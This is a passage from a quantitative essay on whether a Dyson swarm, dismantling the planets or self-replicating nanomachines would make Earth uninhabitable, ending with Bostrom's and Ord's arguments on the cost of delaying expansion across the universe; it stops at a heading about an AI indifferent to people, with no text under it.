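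Peters's model balances the radiation that the cells absorb against what they emit. The cells are grey bodies, which absorb and emit only part of the radiation that a black surface would. They lose efficiency as they heat up in sunlight, so he gives the sphere a black outer layer that radiates heat into space. The best material had a band gap (the minimum energy a photon needs to free an electron in the cell) of about 1.3 electronvolts, compared with 1.1 for silicon. For a sphere at 1 AU, he found a temperature of around 400 K and an efficiency limit of 25%.

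Peters then compared spheres of different sizes. If the sphere is smaller than Earth's orbit, the cells get too hot to work well or the sphere blocks too much of Earth's sunlight. Larger spheres are cooler and more efficient, but they need more material and they warm Earth. Peters concluded that life on Earth could persist only if the sphere were larger than Earth's orbit, and that people would still need a way to control the planet's temperature.

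The heat problem inside Earth's orbit is specific to solar cells. A heat engine could run at 630 K, so Peters's result doesn't rule out the swarm that Armstrong and Sandberg proposed.

Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports that a complete swarm outside Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 K. The black-Earth formula gives a similar figure, 138 K, for a sphere just outside the orbit. If a quarter of the power left the solar system, that warming would fall to about 115 K. A complete sphere at 2.13 AU would cause only about a third of the reported warming, but that would still make Earth uninhabitable.

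### Peters's partial sphere

Peters's compromise is a partial sphere at 2.13 AU that covers 22% of the sky as seen from the Sun. It would turn 4% of the Sun's power into electricity, about 15.6 × 10²⁴ W, and warm Earth by less than 3 K. It would need 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. This silicon would form a layer about 0.2 mm thick, similar to an ordinary solar cell. If the raw material contained as much silicon as Earth does, about 15% by mass, the builders would have to process more than the mass of Mars.

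The predicted warming depends on how the cells radiate. If both faces are equally black, the same energy balance gives about 6 or 7 K of warming for a black Earth. Peters's figure is lower, presumably because the grey inner face emits less than the black outer one. A grey inner face reduces the warming only while the sphere has large gaps. In a complete sphere, it reflects the infrared it doesn't absorb, and radiation builds up inside until there is as much as black walls would produce.

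Peters told pv magazine that his equations are in textbooks and that conservation of energy is enough to settle the questions. If his 3 K of warming comes from such a calculation, it leaves out the changes in water vapour, clouds and ice that amplify Earth's warming. In a simple energy balance, 3 K of warming corresponds to some 10 to 15 W per square metre. Climate scientists' central estimate is that Earth radiates an extra 1.2 W per square metre for each degree of warming, so that much heat would eventually warm the surface by 8 to 12 K. His partial sphere could then be as dangerous as waste heat at several hundred times today's level.

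A sunshade could offset that. The Planetary Sunshade Institute, a nonprofit in Los Angeles, estimates that blocking about 1% of sunlight would cool Earth by about 1 °C, according to Infobae's *Cómo funciona el proyecto de un parasol espacial para reducir el calor* (2026). One of the institute's designs would do this with about 5,000 spinning satellites, each 40 km wide. Qazinform's *Scientists explore giant sunshade to cool Earth* gives their total mass as nearly 70 million tonnes and says the material might come from the Moon. Even ten times that mass would be a tiny fraction of the mass of Peters's swarm. No sunshade could offset the heating from a complete sphere at 2.13 AU, though, because the sphere's infrared would add more heat than all the sunlight Earth now absorbs.

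### Gaps and shadows in a real swarm

So far, "complete" has meant that no light gets through. In *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, Wright also considers collectors in random orbits, which avoid collisions but often pass in front of one another. If their total area is A and the sphere they orbit on has area 4πR², the share of starlight they catch is

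1 − e^(−τ), where τ = A/(4πR²)

| Collector area compared with the full sphere | Sunlight caught | Sunlight that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 63% | 37% |
| 2.3 | 90% | 10% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 1% |

Enough collectors to cover the sphere once would therefore leave Earth more than a third of its light. Catching 99% of the light would take 4.6 times as many. Wright finds that a swarm built to catch most of a star's light would work best with a few times the area of the sphere, which would leave Earth very dim but not completely dark. He also finds that extra mass adds little once a swarm uses about 10% of the starlight. A builder short of material might stop there, but one who wanted all the Sun's power would continue.

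When material is scarce, the best place for collectors is as close to the star as they can survive, because the stronger light more than makes up for their lower efficiency there. An early swarm would therefore probably lie inside Earth's orbit rather than beyond it, and reduce the sunlight reaching Earth.

### Dimming by stage

The table shows how the effects, averaged over Earth's surface, grow as a swarm at Mercury's distance fills in. The years come from the recalculated version of Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, ignoring Mercury's heat limit. The last column assumes that the swarm radiates equally in all directions and that Earth absorbs 95% of the infrared. Earth's energy imbalance today is 1.36 W per square metre.

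| Sunlight blocked | Year reached | Absorbed sunlight lost | Compared with today's imbalance | Net change if the swarm's heat reaches Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 34 | 0.24 W | 0.2 times | +0.085 W |
| 1% | 36 | 2.4 W | 1.8 times | +0.85 W |
| 10% | 38 | 24 W | 18 times | +8.5 W |
| 100% | 41 | 238 W | 175 times | +85 W |

The Sun's output varies by about 0.1% over its 11-year cycle, and few people would notice dimming of that size. The swarm that could launch all of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes within a year would block 0.07% of sunlight, so the dimming it caused would be harmless.

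If none of the swarm's heat reached Earth as infrared, a 1% dimming would cool Earth by about 1 °C by the sunshade institute's figures, or by 2 °C assuming 1.2 W/m² per degree. This is the only stage at which the swarm might help, by cancelling part of the warming from greenhouse gases.

A 10% loss of sunlight is far more dangerous. As ice spreads, it reflects more sunlight and cools the planet further. In several climate models, a loss of between 6% and 11% is enough for the ice to reach the equator. Infrared from the swarm could prevent this because ice absorbs most of it.

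On this schedule, coverage rises from 0.1% to 100% in only seven years, so the first measurable effect would come shortly before the last. If the collectors were heavy, Mercury's heat limit would keep the dimming below 0.5% for more than a century, but thin collectors would largely avoid that delay.

### How fast Earth would cool in the dark

If the swarm blocked all sunlight and sent no heat towards Earth, the planet would start losing about 240 W per square metre with nothing to replace it.

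Land would cool first. The air above each square metre has a mass of about 10 tonnes and takes 10 million joules to warm by one degree, and the top metre or two of soil adds a little more. Without heat from the sea, continents would cool by almost 2 °C a day at first, so most land would be below freezing within one or two weeks. Winds from the ocean would slow the cooling, especially near coasts.

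The sea stores much more heat. With the effective heat capacity that Zhu and Zhu use, the planet's surface would cool by about 8 °C in the first year. Most of the ocean surface would reach its freezing point after about three years, with polar seas freezing first and tropical seas last.

Climate simulations of the asteroid impact 66 million years ago show a similar contrast between land and ocean. When soot blocks nearly all sunlight for a year or more, the continents cool by more than 20 °C and the oceans by no more than about half as much.

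Once the sea surface froze, the ice would insulate the water below. With air 100 degrees colder than the water, the ice would be about 7 metres thick after a year and 20 metres after ten. Freezing the oceans to the bottom would take hundreds of thousands of years. Some microbes and animals around hot springs on the sea floor could survive for a long time, though many of the animals depend on oxygen that plants and algae once made.

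Sunlight would fade gradually as the swarm grew. At the pace of Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the swarm would go from blocking 10% of the light to blocking all of it in a little over two years. Harvests would fail during that time, before the oceans had cooled much.

### The price of a gap

If a Dyson swarm could let through only the rays that would hit Earth, the planet would keep all its sunlight and the swarm would give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output.

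A gap in the swarm costs more because the Sun is a disc rather than a point. Light reaches Earth from every part of that disc, so the gap must be wide enough for someone on Earth to see all of it. The bundle of rays tapers from the Sun's full width at one end to Earth's at the other. At a fraction x of the way from the Sun, its radius is

a = (1 − x)R☉ + xR⊕

where R☉ is 696,000 km and R⊕, the Earth's radius, is 6,378 km. For Mercury's average distance, x is 0.387, which gives about 429,000 km. The gap's share of a sphere with radius r, here 57.9 million km, is then

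πa²/(4πr²) = a²/(4r²) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵

That is one part in 73,000. The gap lets through about 30,000 times more light than Earth needs, because most of that light misses the planet.

This gap has to follow Earth around the Sun. Collectors at Mercury's distance orbit the Sun every 88 days, so they would repeatedly pass through the gap. Each could turn edge-on to the sunlight as it passed. A collector orbiting in the same plane as Earth would have to stay edge-on for about six and a half hours every 116 days.

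Alternatively, the builders could leave a permanent band open all the way around. Its share of the sphere is

(2πr × 2a)/(4πr²) = a/r ≈ 0.74%

Leaving a whole band open would be simpler to plan, but it would let through about 540 times as much sunlight as a single gap that moves with Earth. Collectors in free orbits would still have to turn edge-on each time they crossed the band, because every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit. Hovering sails like those in Sandberg's FAQ could avoid this by staying permanently above or below the band.

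| Way of leaving Earth its light | Share of the Sun's output given up | Delay to six hours of probe launches |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rays that hit Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00001 seconds |
| Gap that follows Earth | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.3 seconds |
| Permanent band | 0.74% | 2 minutes 40 seconds |

Even if the builders left the moving gap open from the first day and growth slowed in proportion to the lost power, a 36-year construction schedule would lengthen by only about four hours. The permanent band would lengthen it by up to about three months.

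A small swarm needs no gap. Its collectors could form a narrow ring at right angles to Earth's orbit, which would pass in front of the Sun only when Earth crossed the ring's plane. For the swarm that blocks 0.07% of the sky, this would happen twice a year, for about 20 hours each time, and would dim the Sun by at most about 12%.

### Keeping out the infrared

Without other precautions, an otherwise complete swarm with a gap for Earth's sunlight would overheat the planet. Earth would receive its normal sunlight through the gap, plus about the same power in infrared from the rest of the swarm. It would then absorb around 560 W per square metre, about twice what a saturated atmosphere can radiate, and the oceans would eventually boil.

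To keep the warming below 1 K, Earth could receive only about 0.4% of the infrared that an evenly radiating swarm would send it. One way to do this is to turn the radiators edge-on to Earth. This would leave the swarm's usable power unchanged, but it would restrict the design of every radiator in view of Earth, and the builders would have to plan for it in advance.

They could also put a mirror between Earth and the swarm, with a hole in the middle for the sunlight. At 2 million km from Earth, the mirror would need to be about 1.7 million km across to hide the swarm's wide disc, and the hole about 31,000 km across. At 100 grams per square metre, the mirror would have less than a millionth of Mercury's mass. Holding such a large sheet in position would be harder than finding the material.

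### Lamps and mirrors instead of a gap

The builders could also close the swarm completely and light Earth artificially. Replacing all the sunlight that reaches Earth would take 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W. With lamps that are 50% efficient and collectors that turn a third of sunlight into electricity, this would use about 10¹⁸ W of sunlight, or 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ of the Sun's output. The lamps would need about 5,000 times less sunlight than the moving gap, because they could aim all their light at Earth.

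Unlike a gap in the swarm, lamps would need equipment and maintenance for as long as anyone wanted to live on Earth. At 1 kilowatt per kilogram, they would have a mass of about 350 billion tonnes, a billionth of Mercury's. They would also have to shed as much heat as they gave out in light, and keep that heat away from Earth. If infrared from the swarm already kept the planet warm, the lamps would have to supply only visible light, about two fifths of the power in sunlight.

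Mirrors inside the swarm could reflect real sunlight to Earth, but they would take up at least as much of the swarm as a gap would. No mirror can make the Sun's surface look brighter than it is, so to provide normal daylight the mirrors would have to look as large from Earth as the Sun does. On the near side of a swarm at Mercury's distance, they would need the same area as the gap. Mirrors farther from Earth would have to be larger.

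## Earth as raw material

A gap in the swarm would let sunlight reach Earth, but the builders might also want the planet's rock and metal. Earth holds about half the mass of the four inner planets, and lifting material into space takes more energy from Earth than from any of the other three.

The table compares the candidates. The planets' figures come from NASA's *Planetary Fact Sheets*, in an archive Aye compiled in 2025, and the Moon's come from the British Astronomical Association's *Sun Moon Planets*. The mass of the asteroid belt comes from Thequantummilkman. The last column uses Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions about efficiency and collector mass to calculate how long a collector at each body's distance from the Sun must run to lift the raw material for another collector.

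| Body | Mass | Energy to lift 1 kg off the surface | Binding energy | Sunlight per m² | Time for a collector to lift its replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt | 2.4 × 10²¹ kg | 0.13 MJ or less | about 10²⁶ J | about 190 W | 2 days or less |
| Moon | 7.3 × 10²² kg | 2.8 MJ | 1.2 × 10²⁹ J | 1,361 W | 6 days |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ kg | 9.0 MJ | 1.8 × 10³⁰ J | 9,083 W | 3 days |
| Mars | 6.4 × 10²³ kg | 12.6 MJ | 4.9 × 10³⁰ J | 586 W | 59 days |
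| Venus | 4.9 × 10²⁴ kg | 54 MJ | 1.6 × 10³² J | 2,601 W | 56 days |
| Earth | 6.0 × 10²⁴ kg | 63 MJ | 2.5 × 10³² J | 1,361 W | 125 days |

Earth would be the slowest to dismantle by a wide margin, taking about 46 times as long as Mercury. Asteroids would be the fastest, despite their weak sunlight. The energy needed per kilogram falls with the square of the radius, so an asteroid about a seventh of Mercury's width is small enough to beat Mercury, not a hundredth as Thequantummilkman suggests. Even Ceres, the largest asteroid, would be faster to dismantle than Mercury.

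These times cover only the energy for lifting. Venus has other drawbacks, including a surface temperature of 737 K and an air pressure 92 times Earth's. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* rejects Venus because of its heat and pressure, and Earth because of its gravity and atmosphere. A builder in a hurry would therefore start with asteroids, the Moon and Mercury, and go on to Mars and Venus only if those ran out.

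Builders probably wouldn't run out of material without Earth. The other bodies in the table have enough mass to build Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm 18 times over. Mercury, Mars and the Moon together could just about supply the silicon for Peters's partial sphere. Dyson's habitable shell would need the mass of Jupiter, and Earth would provide only 0.3% of that. Earth would matter to a builder who wanted somewhat more than the other rocky planets could supply, or who wanted every available kilogram, perhaps for computers or habitats.

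### Taking the whole planet apart

Scientific American's *How Much Energy Would It Take to Blow Earth to Smithereens?* puts Earth's binding energy at around 2 × 10³² J, or about six days of the Sun's output. That figure assumes uniform density, and accounting for Earth's dense core raises it to 2.5 × 10³² J, or seven and a half days of output. Collectors that turned a third of the Sun's output into electricity would take about three weeks to supply that much energy. Orion's Arm's *Planetary Resource Extraction and Disassembly*, a page from a science-fiction world-building project, similarly gives 22 days for an Earth-sized planet.

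The heat limit that slows the dismantling of Mercury also rules out such speeds for Earth. If each joule of work done lifting material leaves a joule of heat at the surface, and the surface keeps its full size, dismantling Earth would take about 270,000 years at a surface temperature of 1,000 K and 3,400 years at 3,000 K. The next table accounts for the shrinking surface and assumes each body has uniform density.

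| Body | Mass lifted per second at 1,000 K | Time at 1,000 K | Time at 3,000 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 760 million t | 3,000 years | 38 years |
| Mercury | 470 million t | 22,000 years | 280 years |
| Mars | 650 million t | 31,000 years | 390 years |
| Venus | 490 million t | 320,000 years | 3,900 years |
| Earth | 460 million t | 410,000 years | 5,000 years |

Earth and Mercury can lose almost the same mass per second. Lifting a kilogram off Earth takes seven times as much energy as lifting one off Mercury, but Earth also has seven times as much surface area to radiate the waste heat.

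The heat limit changes the order of work for a builder who wants all the available material, giving the builder a reason to start on Earth immediately. A large swarm would have ample power to work on every planet at once, so work on one body wouldn't slow work on another. Earth would take longest, so any delay in starting on it would delay the whole project. A builder who only wants collectors sooner would gain much less from starting on Earth, because adding it would raise the combined flow of material from the Moon and the other three planets by about a fifth.

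No one could live on Earth at 1,000 K. To limit eventual warming to 10 K, including the warming from added water vapour, waste heat would have to stay below about 12 W per square metre. At that limit, launchers could remove three trillion tonnes a year, and dismantling the planet would take more than a billion years.

### Taking only the surface

People and other life depend on a thin layer of the planet, so removing a tiny share of Earth's mass could kill them. A full swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, with collectors of 10 grams per square metre, has a mass of 4.2 × 10²⁰ kg. That is only 0.007% of Earth's mass, but it equals a layer of rock a kilometre thick over all land, and more rock would be needed if some of it were unusable.

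With collectors of the same thickness, the small swarm that could launch all of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes in a year would need only as much rock as a layer 70 centimetres deep across all of Earth's land. Digging up that layer would remove the topsoil everywhere. The same amount of rock could come from one pit five kilometres deep covering about the area of Wales, which would leave most of the land alone.

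Launching the rock would do more damage than digging it up. If the launchers released one joule of heat for each joule of lifting energy, launching that much rock from Earth in ten years would produce about 115 W of heat per square metre averaged over the planet, more than twice the amount that would start a runaway greenhouse. Spreading the launches over about a century would reduce this to 12 W per square metre.

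### Ten and twenty doublings on the ground

Ordinary industrial growth could use up Earth's surface even if no one shipped rock into space. The table gives a rough idea of how fast by scaling up in proportion from today's approximate figures. People extract about 100 billion tonnes of material a year, including fuel and crops, and all existing buildings, roads and machines weigh about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Solar panels in sunny places average about 40 W per square metre.

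| | Today | After 10 doublings | After 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of panels needed to supply all energy | 0.3% of land | 3.3 times all land | 3,300 times all land |
| Material extracted each year, as a layer over all land | 0.25 mm | 25 cm | 260 m |
| Buildings, roads and machines, as a layer over all land | 3 mm | 3 m | 3 km |
| Waste heat per m² of Earth, if none of the energy is solar or wind | 0.04 W | 40 W | 40,000 W |

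Real industry wouldn't grow in exact proportion. Recycling would reduce the digging, and an automated economy would need more metal and less food. But even a tenfold saving would postpone each figure by only a little over three doublings.

Solar panels would cover all land after a little more than eight doublings of energy use. After seven doublings they would cover about 40%, so most of the remaining farmland and forest would disappear within little more than one doubling. Floating panels on the sea would allow fewer than two more doublings. Nuclear power needs far less land, but after ten doublings its waste heat would bring Earth close to the runaway greenhouse limit. After 20 doublings, the surface would have to reach about 900 K to radiate the heat away.

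Fresh water could run short earlier. People withdraw about 4,000 cubic kilometres a year, and roughly 110,000 fall on land as rain and snow. After five doublings, withdrawals would exceed this supply unless industry reused water or purified seawater. The air's carbon dioxide contains only about 900 billion tonnes of carbon. If carbon from the air made up 1% of the material industry used after ten doublings, industry would use it all in less than a year, and plants would stop growing before it ran out.

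Growth of this kind would therefore make Earth uninhabitable around the eighth to tenth doubling, while the planet still had practically all its mass.

### Machines that feed on living things

A faster route would use living things as raw material. In 1986, Drexler warned that tiny self-copying machines could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a scenario known as "grey goo". In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) tried to calculate how quickly this could happen.

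Rock contains little carbon and almost no usable energy, while living matter contains plenty of both. Freitas estimates that each square metre of land carries about 10 kg of living matter, containing ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to that area in an eight-hour day. Burning the whole biosphere, about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, would release about 10²³ J, equal to about 170 years of world energy supply at today's rate. Earth absorbs the same amount from the Sun in ten days.

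The smallest self-replicating machine Freitas considers has 70 million atoms and copies itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed its descendants, they would consume the biosphere in about two hours. Wind would take a month to spread them around the world from a single site, but only six hours if they were released at 10,000 sites.

Heat sets a stricter limit. Once the machines release as much heat as a chosen temperature allows, they can add only a fixed mass per second, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Freitas calculates the length of the last doubling, in which the machines go from half of their final mass to all of it:

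t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

Here E is the heat released, R the Earth's radius, T its temperature and P the incoming sunlight, 1.75 × 10¹⁷ W. The factor ε is the fraction of a perfect emitter's radiation that the surface emits, 0.97. In this simple model, the Earth's temperature is 281 K without the machines. If it is allowed to reach 285 K, the machines can release heat at 10¹⁶ W. With Freitas's value for E, 5 × 10²³ J, the last doubling then takes 19 months.

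This is the source of his best-known result, that machines that warmed the Earth by about 4 °C would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere. But the 20 months cover only the last doubling. By his rule, the whole heat-limited phase lasts twice as long, or about three years.

His value for E also seems too high. He assumes 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram of finished machine, then multiplies by the mass of the entire biosphere. Yet he expects only 23% of that mass to become machines, and half of those machines would already exist when the last doubling began. Correcting for both reduces the last doubling to about two months and the heat-limited phase to about four. The lower value also fits the fuel supply better, since his 5 × 10²³ J is five times what burning the biosphere would release.

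The 4 °C estimate is also uncertain, because the model omits the greenhouse effect and the oceans. Balbi and Lingam's formula gives about 6 °C for the same heat. Water vapour would add to that warming, while the oceans would delay it.

Freitas considers machines that don't consume living things. Some could use rock and sunlight, like lichens. Working over all land at 30% efficiency, they would take 2.6 years to turn the top centimetre into copies of themselves, using about the same power as the solar industry that covers all land after eight doublings. Others could float in the air and build themselves from its gases. In theory, they could block all sunlight two days after the first one started copying itself.

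### Detection and defence

Freitas concludes that watchful authorities could detect every scenario he examined early enough to respond. Satellites could look for unexplained warm spots on land. Thermometers near the sea floor could reveal machines there once their total mass worldwide reached about 20,000 tonnes. Airborne machines would leave the least time to respond. Complete darkness would come three and a half hours after the Sun had dimmed by 1%, though air samples might reveal the machines earlier. He proposes clearing the air with small robots that carry fine nets and can't copy themselves. He calls for an immediate international moratorium on building replicators that can forage on their own.

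Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had already objected to this kind of defence in 2000, warning that a protective shield of small machines might attack the biosphere itself, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body. In response to a proposal to give up the research altogether, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues that a ban would fail and would mainly slow the responsible groups who might develop defences.

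Surveillance is most useful against an accident or a secret attack. It would offer little protection from a builder who worked openly and was too powerful to stop.

### Doubts about dry nanotechnology

All this assumes "dry" nanotechnology, in which rigid, diamond-like machines build molecules piece by piece, whereas cells do their chemistry in water with soft molecules. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that the dry version could not work, because a machine's "fingers" would be too thick to fit around a reaction and too sticky to let go of an atom. Drexler replied that enzymes build molecules without fingers. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, and that water-based chemistry can't make many of the materials engineers want.

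In a mailing-list post, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) raised a narrower problem with the airborne machines. They would have to be made entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, but most moderately large designs also need heavier atoms. Freitas himself calls such a machine very difficult to build. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that real replicators would probably wear out or be damaged after a limited number of copies, so endless doubling is unrealistic.

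In 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturing with molecular machines doesn't require machines that roam and feed themselves, and that a fixed factory with purified supplies would be simpler and more efficient. An accident is therefore less likely, because someone would have to deliberately design a machine that forages. Researchers can move single atoms with special microscopes, but nobody has built a machine that copies itself in this way, so Freitas's numbers are limits on a hypothetical technology.

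The biosphere would also be a poor source of energy and carbon for a builder with access to space. The Sun emits as much energy in about a quarter of a millisecond as the entire biosphere stores chemically, and carbonate rocks contain roughly 10,000 times as much carbon as the biosphere.

### Using Earth's factories first

Earth's industry is a stronger reason to use it early than its mass. Earth has the only existing mines, chip factories and power stations, as well as concentrated ores, carbon, water, and air and rivers that carry away heat. Every plan for expanding into space therefore has to begin with equipment from Earth.

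That equipment could make up a very small share of Earth's mass. A million tonnes is 10,000 times the mass of NASA's lunar seed, but that much rock would form a cube about 72 metres across. Lifting it out of Earth's gravity would take at least 6.3 × 10¹⁶ J, which the world now supplies in less than an hour, though rockets would use several times more.

Earth's atmosphere makes cheaper alternatives to rockets harder to build. Cargo leaving a launcher at sea level at escape velocity would meet a pressure of about 750 atmospheres. The pressure would be about two atmospheres on Mars and almost zero on Mercury or the Moon. Rockets avoid the problem by gaining most of their speed above the dense air, but they have to carry their fuel. Any very large flow of cargo would be much easier to launch from somewhere other than Earth.

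How long a builder in a hurry should keep expanding on Earth depends on how fast industry can grow there and in space. If factories on Earth double every year and those at Mercury every eight and a half months, as in the later stages of Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, each doubling on Earth after a working seed could have left wastes three and a half months. If factories in space take two years to double, as in NASA's lunar design, each doubling on Earth saves a year. The builder would then have a reason to keep growing on Earth, where eight to ten doublings are enough to make the planet uninhabitable.

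## Would the fastest schedule spare Earth?

Whether a builder would ruin Earth to save time depends on how much that time is worth. Two philosophers have estimated its value, which looks enormous or negligible depending on the units.

### Lives lost per second

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives go unlived for each second that people delay settling the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He counted about 10¹³ stars in it. Computers powered by a single star could perform some 10⁴² operations a second, a figure he took from Bradbury's *Matrioshka Brains*, and simulating a human brain takes at most about 10¹⁷. The number of simulated people who could live at the same time is therefore

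10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each simulated person lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer for each second. Bostrom also gave a lower estimate that doesn't rely on simulations. It assumes ten billion biological people around each star, and the loss still exceeds ten trillion lives per second.

Bostrom concluded that whether settlement happens matters far more than when, even though these numbers seem to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically bring settlement forward by only years or decades. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of potential. He calculated that lowering it by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years, which is 1% of a billion. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on "astronomical waste",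 many later writers use the term for the loss from a failed expansion rather than a late one.

But Bostrom's argument is a reason to protect the expansion, not Earth itself. If a plan ruined Earth without making settlement less likely, a total utilitarian could object only to the harm done to those living here, which is tiny compared with the numbers above.

Bostrom reached a different result for people who care only about those who exist now or will exist regardless. They have a reason to hurry, because people alive today may die of old age before they can benefit from advanced technology. But people alive today live on Earth, so this view gives no reason to make the planet uninhabitable unless everyone has moved elsewhere first.

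### Galaxies lost per year

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated how much slips out of reach each year. A light signal sent today could eventually reach anything now within 16.5 billion light years, a region with about 20 billion galaxies. (Armstrong and Sandberg's counts are lower because they included only bright galaxies and assumed coasting probes.) The radius of this region shrinks by one light year per year. Since volume rises with the cube of the radius, the share lost each year is

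3 × 1 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is about one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion. Multiplying it by his unrounded estimate of 17.5 billion galaxies gives about three galaxies a year. He puts the number of stars in the region at 10²¹ to 10²³, and the table uses the lower figure.

| Delay | Share of the region lost | Galaxies lost | Stars lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
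| 1 second | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | – | 5,800 |
| 4 hours | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0015 | 80 million |
| 1 month | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.3 | 15 billion |
| 1 year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 | 180 billion |
| 10 years | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 32 | 1.8 trillion |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 3 million | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ |

These are averages, since galaxies bound together by gravity become unreachable as a group. Slower probes reach fewer galaxies but lose nearly the same share of them each year. Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes, which could reach 762 million bright galaxies, would lose about one every seven years.

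A ten-year delay therefore costs less than two billionths of the total, but also 32 galaxies. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, argues that the share is what matters, and rejects "a grand strategy of haste". Whether a strict maximizer would agree depends on what else the delay changes. Suppose the expected value of a plan is

V = pqN(1 − rt)

where p is the chance that the expansion succeeds, q the value achieved in each galaxy, N the number of galaxies within reach today, r the share lost per year and t the delay in years. If two plans differ only in t, the earlier one has the higher value, so the maximizer chooses it even to save a single star. If waiting also raises p or q, the maximizer should wait whenever the improvement is larger than rt. A one-year delay pays for itself if it raises the chance of success by one part in 5 billion.

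On Bostrom's lower figure, each star could support ten billion people, slightly more than are alive today, for as long as it shines. Each second of delay loses thousands of stars. A total utilitarian would therefore conclude that the well-being of everyone on Earth can't by itself justify even a one-second delay, although a tiny improvement in the chance of success could.

Rapid expansion is somewhat less urgent because delay loses little at first. Probes travelling at a constant fraction of light speed would reach 99% of the available galaxies within 100 billion years. The first galaxies lost to delay would be among the remaining 1%, where many of today's stars will have burnt out by then. Little energy is lost as unused starlight in the meantime, since stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas dropping matter into a black hole can release about 5.7%.

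A civilization that wanted to maximize computation would have reason to send probes quickly, but it might wait to use most of its energy. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years the same energy could in theory support a trillion times as much computation, though he notes that other researchers dispute the strategy of waiting.

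The calculation also assumes that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating. If it doesn't, distant galaxies may never become unreachable, and a delay would mean losing much less. Current measurements fit the standard model, but Ord says it isn't settled science.

### The critical path to the first launch

The critical path is the chain of steps that determines the earliest date a project can finish. For the first intergalactic launches, those steps are developing a working seed, growing industry in space, and building the launcher. Earth's factories stay on the critical path only while sending more equipment from them would make the launches happen sooner.

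Each additional doubling of industry on Earth lets the builder send twice as much equipment, which saves one doubling in space. If the builder waits for k more doublings on Earth, the time saved is

k × (doubling time in space − doubling time on Earth)

A negative result means waiting delays the launches. The formula assumes that the builder sends the same share of Earth's industry each time and that industry in space grows at a constant rate.

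Energy use becomes high enough to warm Earth by 10 K after a little over eight doublings from today's level, if the effect of water vapour is included. After eight more doublings, industry would release about 3,100 W per square metre of Earth's surface, roughly nine times the average incoming sunlight. If energy use doubled every year, the total heat released by then would be only about a ninth of the amount needed to bring the oceans to boiling point. Factories cooled with deep seawater might therefore keep working for some time after the surface had become deadly.

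| Doubling time on Earth | Doubling time in space | Effect of eight more doublings on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.5 months | Launches come 2 years 4 months later |
| 1 year | 1 year | No change |
| 1 year | 2 years | Launches come 8 years earlier |
| 1 month | 2 months | Launches come 8 months earlier |
| 1 month | 1 year | Launches come 7 years 4 months earlier |

Protecting Earth causes almost no delay if industry grows quickly in space. Suppose Earth's industry doubles every year and engineers take five years to develop a working seed. By then waste heat has reached 1.3 W per square metre, enough for about 1 °C of eventual warming. If industry at Mercury then doubles every eight and a half months, waiting for a sixth doubling on Earth would only delay the first launches, so the fastest plan is to send the seed as soon as it works. Earth's industry can stop growing at that point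 without affecting the schedule. Leaving a gap in the swarm for Earth's sunlight would add about four hours to a 36-year schedule.

If factories in space take two years to double, each further year of growth on Earth after year five brings the launches forward by a year. A builder in a hurry would cross the heat threshold in year eight and might keep growing on Earth until year 16. Stopping at the threshold instead would delay the launches by eight years and lose the builder about 1.5 billionths of the reachable universe, or 25 galaxies.

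The slower case is at least as plausible for the first generations of equipment, which would have to operate without Earth's air, water and rich ores.

A builder could also limit the loss of reachable galaxies by moving the project to another star. At 80% of light speed, one of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes would reach Alpha Centauri, 4.4 light years away, in five and a half years. Launching it would take about three years of today's world energy supply. If the replicator built its swarm there, the main launches would come about five and a half years late, and about 17 galaxies, or a billionth of the total, would move out of reach. At 10% of light speed, the trip would take 44 years and about 140 galaxies would be lost. Moving the project would leave the Solar System almost untouched, but it requires a working launcher, a 30-gram replicator and suitable raw material around Alpha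 Centauri.

### An AI that does not care about people

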